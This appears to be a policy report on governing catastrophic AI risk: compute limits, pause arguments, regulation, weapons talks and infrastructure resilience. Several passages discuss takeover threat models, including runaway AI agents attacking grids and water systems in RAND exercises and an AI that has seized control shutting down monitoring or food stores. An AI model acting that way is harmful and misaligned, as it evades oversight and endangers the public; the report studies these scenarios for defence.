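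Better training methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit on computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about four and a half years, or less if AI speeds up the research. The treaty draft therefore also restricts some research. This would be far harder to police than chips because a new method can fit in a few pages of text.

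### The cost of lost benefits

Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers who studied extinction, opposes a halt because people would give up AI's benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. Those benefits could include saving lives. If more advanced AI would save a million people a year by speeding up medicine, a pause that delayed this by five years would result in five million deaths that AI would have prevented.

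Supporters of a pause reply that a delay is temporary and extinction is permanent. Counting only people alive now, the pause would save more lives than it cost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than:

5 million ÷ 8.2 billion = about 0.06 percentage points

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, so the pause would have to remove about a seventh of that risk. The AI specialists put the chance at 3%, in which case the pause would have to remove only a fiftieth. Supporters also point out that a ban on superintelligence would still let doctors use the AI they already have.

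The calculation supports a pause only if the pause reduces the risk. If only the more careful countries joined, the risk might not fall, and it could rise if a more reckless developer took the lead. A five-year pause would also help little if researchers made no progress on safety in that time. RAND's objection is therefore strongest against a pause by one country, and weaker against one that all the leading developers had to follow and inspectors could check.

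### The case against strict regulation

Opponents of strict rules argue that legislators are regulating harms they can't yet describe. Hochul complained that New York's original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company can't easily obey a rule if neither it nor the regulator knows what counts as compliance.

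Companies needed technical standards to comply with the European Union's AI rules, but the standards were late, and so were the national bodies meant to check compliance. The EU concluded that the burden was heavier than expected and cited competitiveness and innovation as reasons to simplify the rules. It did not delay the duties on the most powerful models. The AI Office gained its full powers to investigate and fine on 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

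In the United States, the Trump administration wants one national law instead of a patchwork of state laws. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White say New York's 72-hour deadline adds to the patchwork because it is so different from California's 15 days. The White House has threatened states with lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP. A single law would be simpler for developers, but it would protect people only if it were at least as strong as the state laws it replaced.

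Trump's main concern is China. Reuters reported that he said in November he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't put the United States far behind. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". On this view, strict rules at home would leave a rival government with the most powerful technology without making anyone safer.

The investor Marc Andreessen adds in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that large companies welcome regulation because it keeps small competitors out. He invests in AI start-ups, so he has an interest in the question, but regulation does risk shutting out small companies when every company faces the same costs. California and New York have mostly avoided this by exempting smaller developers from the heaviest duties. The argument about China is harder to answer with a national law. The EU act covers any company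 that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, but no country can regulate a model that a foreign government builds for itself.

### What governments have agreed so far

The widest international effort is the UN's. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report on 1 July 2026, with the central warning that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing abilities. Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Governments discussed the findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the panel will report again before the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel can inform governments but can't inspect a laboratory or fine anyone, and its work doesn't cover military AI.

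Britain wants a more specific agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, which is still only a proposal. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four subjects for the compact: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has also suggested that international principles should come before a British AI law, so slow talks could delay that law.

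An agreement without the United States and China would leave out the countries that produce most of the strongest models. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said in its account of the talks that AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this.

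Being "involved" in a decision could mean very little. The Israeli officers who spoke of spending about 20 seconds on each suspect Lavender identified were involved in every decision. To protect civilians, an agreement would have to specify what a person must check and how much time they must have to check it.

In September, the two governments took a more practical step by announcing a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The victim of an attack may not know at first who is responsible, as happened with Hugging Face. If runaway agents broke into a power grid during a crisis, the victim might blame a foreign government, and a quick message through the channel could prevent retaliation.

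### The talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block any proposal. Halfway through a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported legally binding rules (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Russia and the United States blocked the rules, and little was left of them by the end of the week (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

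1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly set out how existing law applies.
4. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer promised a treaty.
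5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The UN arms conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 and that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text, as does Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). American officials have long argued that the existing laws of war cover these weapons and that the weapons' greater precision could spare civilians.

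The majority could now write a treaty outside the CCW. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s after the CCW failed to ban them, and members of the resulting treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start without them too, and it would be harder to enforce. Inspectors can count mines, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for approval.

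## Reducing the damage whatever its cause

A waterworks whose staff can run the pumps by hand is better protected against a hostile AI agent, a criminal, a software fault and a storm. Its managers don't have to predict which of these will happen or identify the cause afterwards. This is the main advantage of general protection over rules for AI developers.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises RAND ran in 2025 to test how officials would respond to an attack without knowing who was behind it. Fifty officials, former officials and researchers played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players saw the attack as an act of war if China was responsible, but they needed China's help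 to lock down networks quickly if the cause was a runaway AI agent. They couldn't treat China as an attacker and seek its help at the same time, so they looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense either way, such as strengthening the cyber defences of infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI accidents may be inevitable even if developers try to prevent them. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied systems that leave operators no time to correct mistakes and whose parts interact in unforeseen ways. Adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems makes both problems worse. Jackson concludes that countries should compete for the largest net benefit from AI. A country that gains $400 billion a year and loses $100 billion to accidents does better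 than one that gains $500 billion and loses $300 billion. He relies on analogies and imagined futures, so he can't say how common serious accidents will be. But many of the protections that would limit the damage from accidents would be worth having anyway, because storms and ordinary faults will continue.

### An attacker can change route

General protection works less well against an intelligent opponent than against accidents. An attacker might have three ways to black out a city, with a 10%, 8% and 2% chance of success. If engineers block the first, the attacker will try the second and still have an 8% chance. If the same figures were the yearly chances of three kinds of accident, blocking the most likely kind would halve the expected number of accidents, because preventing one kind doesn't make the others more likely.

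An attacker could also combine methods. RAND's extinction study, as quoted in The Sociable, gives the example of a disease released alongside nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres. In that case, the disease might not need to kill more than 99% of the people it infected. The Existential Risk Observatory's objection that an advanced system need not keep to the methods RAND studied also applies here. If an AI system had already taken control, it could shut down the monitoring or seize the food stores.

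Protection near the end of the chain from cause to harm is harder to get around. Grain stores help people after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or a cyberattack on shipping, whereas a control on one chemical blocks only the attacks that require that chemical.

### Fewer nuclear weapons

In Scientific American, Vermeer proposes a safeguard against each of the three threats his RAND team studied: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on potent greenhouse gases and better disease surveillance. He notes that these measures would reduce the risk of extinction whether or not AI was the cause.

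Cutting nuclear arsenals limits the damage from a false alarm or a reckless order, though it doesn't prevent either. Fewer explosions mean fewer burning cities, less soot and a smaller famine. The benefit depends heavily on which warheads a country cuts. About 2,440 of the world's 12,187 warheads are outside military stockpiles, most of them retired, so dismantling them would shrink the total by a fifth without reducing what countries could launch tomorrow.

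Warheads on high alert are the more urgent concern. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that there are 2,100 to 2,200 of them, more than the 2,000 in the largest war scenario that the US National Academies proposed for study. Taking missiles off high alert would give leaders more time to discover that a warning was false.

No treaty now limits the largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026. Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's limits while the two countries negotiated, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). SIPRI expects the world's total number of warheads to start rising after decades of decline.

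On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. But Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before China negotiates. The association proposes that the three countries, with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they talk. Governments that see nuclear weapons as their best guarantee against attack will resist going further, and none will cut much unless it can check that its rivals are cutting too.

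### Restricting the most potent greenhouse gases

RAND's extreme-warming scenario depends on someone making hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas, so the obvious way to prevent it is to block production. Part of the necessary law already exists. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 commits more than 160 countries to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases common in refrigerators and air conditioners, by at least 80% over about three decades. Scientists expect this to avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, a benefit that would justify the amendment even if AI posed no danger.

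But the amendment covers only HFCs. Sulphur hexafluoride, which electricity companies use as an insulator, warms the planet more than 20,000 times as strongly as the same mass of carbon dioxide. The European Union is phasing it out of new electrical equipment, but no treaty limits its global production.

Scientists can detect secret emissions. In 2018 they reported that yearly emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. A programme on RAND's scale, spread over ten years, would have to make more than six times those 13,000 tonnes every day.

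Air monitoring would miss gas that an attacker stored in tanks, and The Sociable's account of the scenario includes stockpiling before release. Inspectors would then have to watch the raw materials. Making 30 million tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride a year would take roughly 48 million tonnes of fluorspar, the main ore of fluorine, and the world mines only about a fifth of that. Phosphate rock is another possible source of fluorine, but an expansion of mining on this scale would be very hard to hide.

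### Noticing an epidemic sooner

Disease surveillance means looking for unusual infections in patients, animals, sewage and travellers. It can't stop a release, but it gives people time to isolate themselves and gives laboratories a head start on tests and vaccines. The benefit can be large because epidemics grow exponentially:

reduction in cases at detection = 2^(days gained ÷ doubling time in days)

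If cases in an outbreak double every three days, detecting it two weeks earlier means facing about one twenty-fifth as many cases. Governments lose that advantage if they then spend two weeks debating how to respond.

Under the International Health Regulations, countries must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that an event might be an international emergency. The rule works only if someone notices the event and the government is willing to report it. The United States, which has many of the best laboratories, left the WHO in January 2026. Most routine tests look for known diseases, so to find a newly designed virus, laboratories may have to read all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more.

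AI could help with that work. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls on the United States to invest in AI-enabled surveillance and diagnostics, and in methods for tracing where a disease came from.

RAND has also proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological weapons, which Axios covered in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The measures would control access to dangerous information and materials, detect misuse early and deter attackers. One would give only legitimate scientists access to the biological data most open to misuse. The objection is that open data has helped researchers find cures, and checks on access could slow that work.

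RAND considers preparedness a deterrent because an attack is less attractive if it will probably fail. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* makes a similar case. Preparedness could influence a government that wants a military advantage, but it would do little to discourage someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't mind failing, and it can't deter accidents.

### What officials asked for in a biological emergency

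In the pandemic exercises that Shenk and colleagues ran for RAND, the AI-designed virus escaped by accident, while several governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The players therefore had to treat the sick and prevent an arms race at the same time.

They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. They also wanted closer monitoring of who was acquiring such weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. The researchers suggest turning these capabilities into "playbooks", response plans written before an emergency. These would have to settle questions that divided the players, including whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular groups, and what kind of attack would justify retaliation.

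These rankings are evidence of what experienced people feel they lack. They don't measure how many lives better surveillance would have saved, because RAND didn't replay the pandemic with a stronger system. Early warning would be useful whether a virus escapes by accident or extremists engineer it, though only the extremists could be deterred. In O'Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, an exercise from February 2025, extremists engineered a virus with AI's help and it killed 60 million people.

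### Keeping electricity, water, hospitals and food going

For an essential service, what matters is whether supplies last until engineers have made repairs:

days without service = repair time − days of reserves

A hospital with four days of generator fuel would be without power for six days of a ten-day blackout. It could cut that to two days by storing twice as much fuel or using half as much electricity. Repairing the grid four days sooner would have the same effect and help everyone else who had lost power.

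| Service | Fallback | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Switches that engineers can work by hand, and spare equipment | A large transformer can take two to four years to replace |
| Water | Hand-operated valves, mechanical limits on chemicals, and storage tanks | Many towns store only a day or two of treated water |
| Hospitals | Generators, paper records and stocks of medicine | Fuel and medicine run out if roads or suppliers fail |
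| Food | Grain stores, and feeding people grain meant for livestock | World stocks would last about four months, and China holds roughly half |

Grain reserves alone couldn't prevent famine after a severe nuclear winter, which could last for years. Livestock eat more than a third of the world's cereals, so diverting their feed to people would save many lives. Governments would also have to keep trade open so that countries short of food could buy it from those with reserves.

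Manual operation depends on people who remember how to do it. When hackers locked the computers of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, staff kept many plants running with paper orders, and retired workers came back to help. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars. A firm that has relied on AI agents for 20 years may have no such workers to call, so it would need regular drills with the software switched off.

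The players in RAND's cyberattack exercises wanted manual backups, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a secure way to communicate. They also wanted to be able to shut down infected machines without shutting down everything, which they thought the US government could not do well. A remote off switch in every robot and pump might be useful, but an attacker who gained control of it could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. Some players therefore suggested building physical switches into the machines.

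European law already requires some of this planning. Operators of essential services such as energy, water and health care must manage cyber risks, keep backups and plan for recovery. A separate directive gave governments until July 2026 to identify their critical operators, including some in the food supply. Once identified, those operators have ten months to prepare for other hazards such as sabotage and natural disasters. In the United States, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks and write an emergency plan. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to states' regular inspections of water systems, but withdrew the requirement after several states sued.

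The usual objection to keeping spare transformers and trained staff is that they are expensive and seem wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong. A private utility also gets only part of the benefit, since its customers bear most of the harm from a long blackout. Without a legal minimum or public money, it will probably keep smaller reserves than its customers need.

### Rules for data centres

Environmental rules for AI can also reduce damage whatever its cause. A limit on a data centre's water use protects a river equally well whether the servers run an AI model or a video-streaming service, so most of the rules in force apply to data centres in general.

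| Aim | In force in 2026 | Proposed or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | EU data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy and water use every year | California's governor vetoed a bill on reporting water use in 2025 |
| Clean power | Ireland requires new data centres to match at least 80% of their yearly demand with new Irish renewable power, after a transition period | A worldwide clean-power standard for AI |
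| Siting and the grid | Texas can have large new data centres disconnected when power runs short | Wider bans on building where water is scarce |
| Total use | The EU caps emissions from power stations, but not data centres' energy use | Caps on data-centre energy, and "compute budgets" |

Disclosure is the easiest first step. A town can't judge whether it has enough water for a data centre if the operator won't reveal how much the centre needs. The EU publishes only combined figures, so residents may still not learn how much a nearby centre uses. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record their models' energy use, but they have to show regulators the figures only on request.

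The effect of a clean-power rule depends on how regulators count clean power. A data centre that runs day and night can buy enough solar power to match its yearly use and still run on gas power at night. Requiring centres to match their use with clean power every hour would prevent this, but it costs more because they need batteries or another clean source at night. Ireland requires new data centres to provide generators or batteries that can match their demand. This protects other customers from shortages, but some centres will probably meet the requirement with gas.

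The Texas rule is also a form of emergency planning. If the grid can't supply everyone, disconnecting a data centre may keep the power on in homes and hospitals.

### Resource caps and taxes

O'Neill and colleagues want limits that efficiency gains can't undo. A resource cap limits the physical amount of energy or materials that people may use. For AI, it could restrict the electricity data centres use or give each developer a compute budget, a fixed allowance of computing. If governments had capped data centres at the 485 TWh they used in 2025, a tenfold gain in efficiency would have allowed ten times as many tasks, but the rebound effect could not have raised electricity use above the cap. If automated industry kept doubling, a wider cap on energy could limit waste heat in the same way.

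O'Neill and colleagues also suggest Pigouvian taxes, which charge users for the environmental damage they cause. Unlike a cap, a tax doesn't guarantee any particular total. At an illustrative $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a tax would add about 4.2 cents to the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity with average carbon emissions. Few users would notice the increase, which would be less than two-thousandths of a cent for a typical chatbot prompt and about two cents for a long, high-resolution video clip.

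The tax could have much more influence on where companies build. A 40-megawatt data centre would owe about $22 million a year on India's grid and $1.3 million on Switzerland's. That gap would favour cleaner grids if both countries charged the tax, but if only Switzerland did, companies would have a reason to leave.

A serious objection to any local rule is that companies may build their data centres elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 for about three years, and many developers built in neighbouring Johor, Malaysia, where most electricity comes from fossil fuels. In an extreme case, if a Swiss rule halved the emissions from the country's data centres but caused 3% of their computing to move to India, the extra emissions there would cancel the whole saving.

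But companies can't always move so easily. Services that need a quick response have to be fairly close to their users, and developers are already competing for scarce grid connections, which gives governments with spare capacity some bargaining power. Relocation also matters less for water than for carbon. A rule that pushes a data centre out of a drought-stricken district to a place with plenty of rain has still protected the water that the district's farmers use.

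A cap would also make computing more expensive, and somebody would have to decide how to ration it. If companies bid for shares, an advertiser might outbid a hospital. Governments could reserve some capacity for medicine and other public services, but they would have to judge which uses deserved it. No country has yet adopted a compute budget for environmental reasons, so its drawbacks and benefits are both uncertain.
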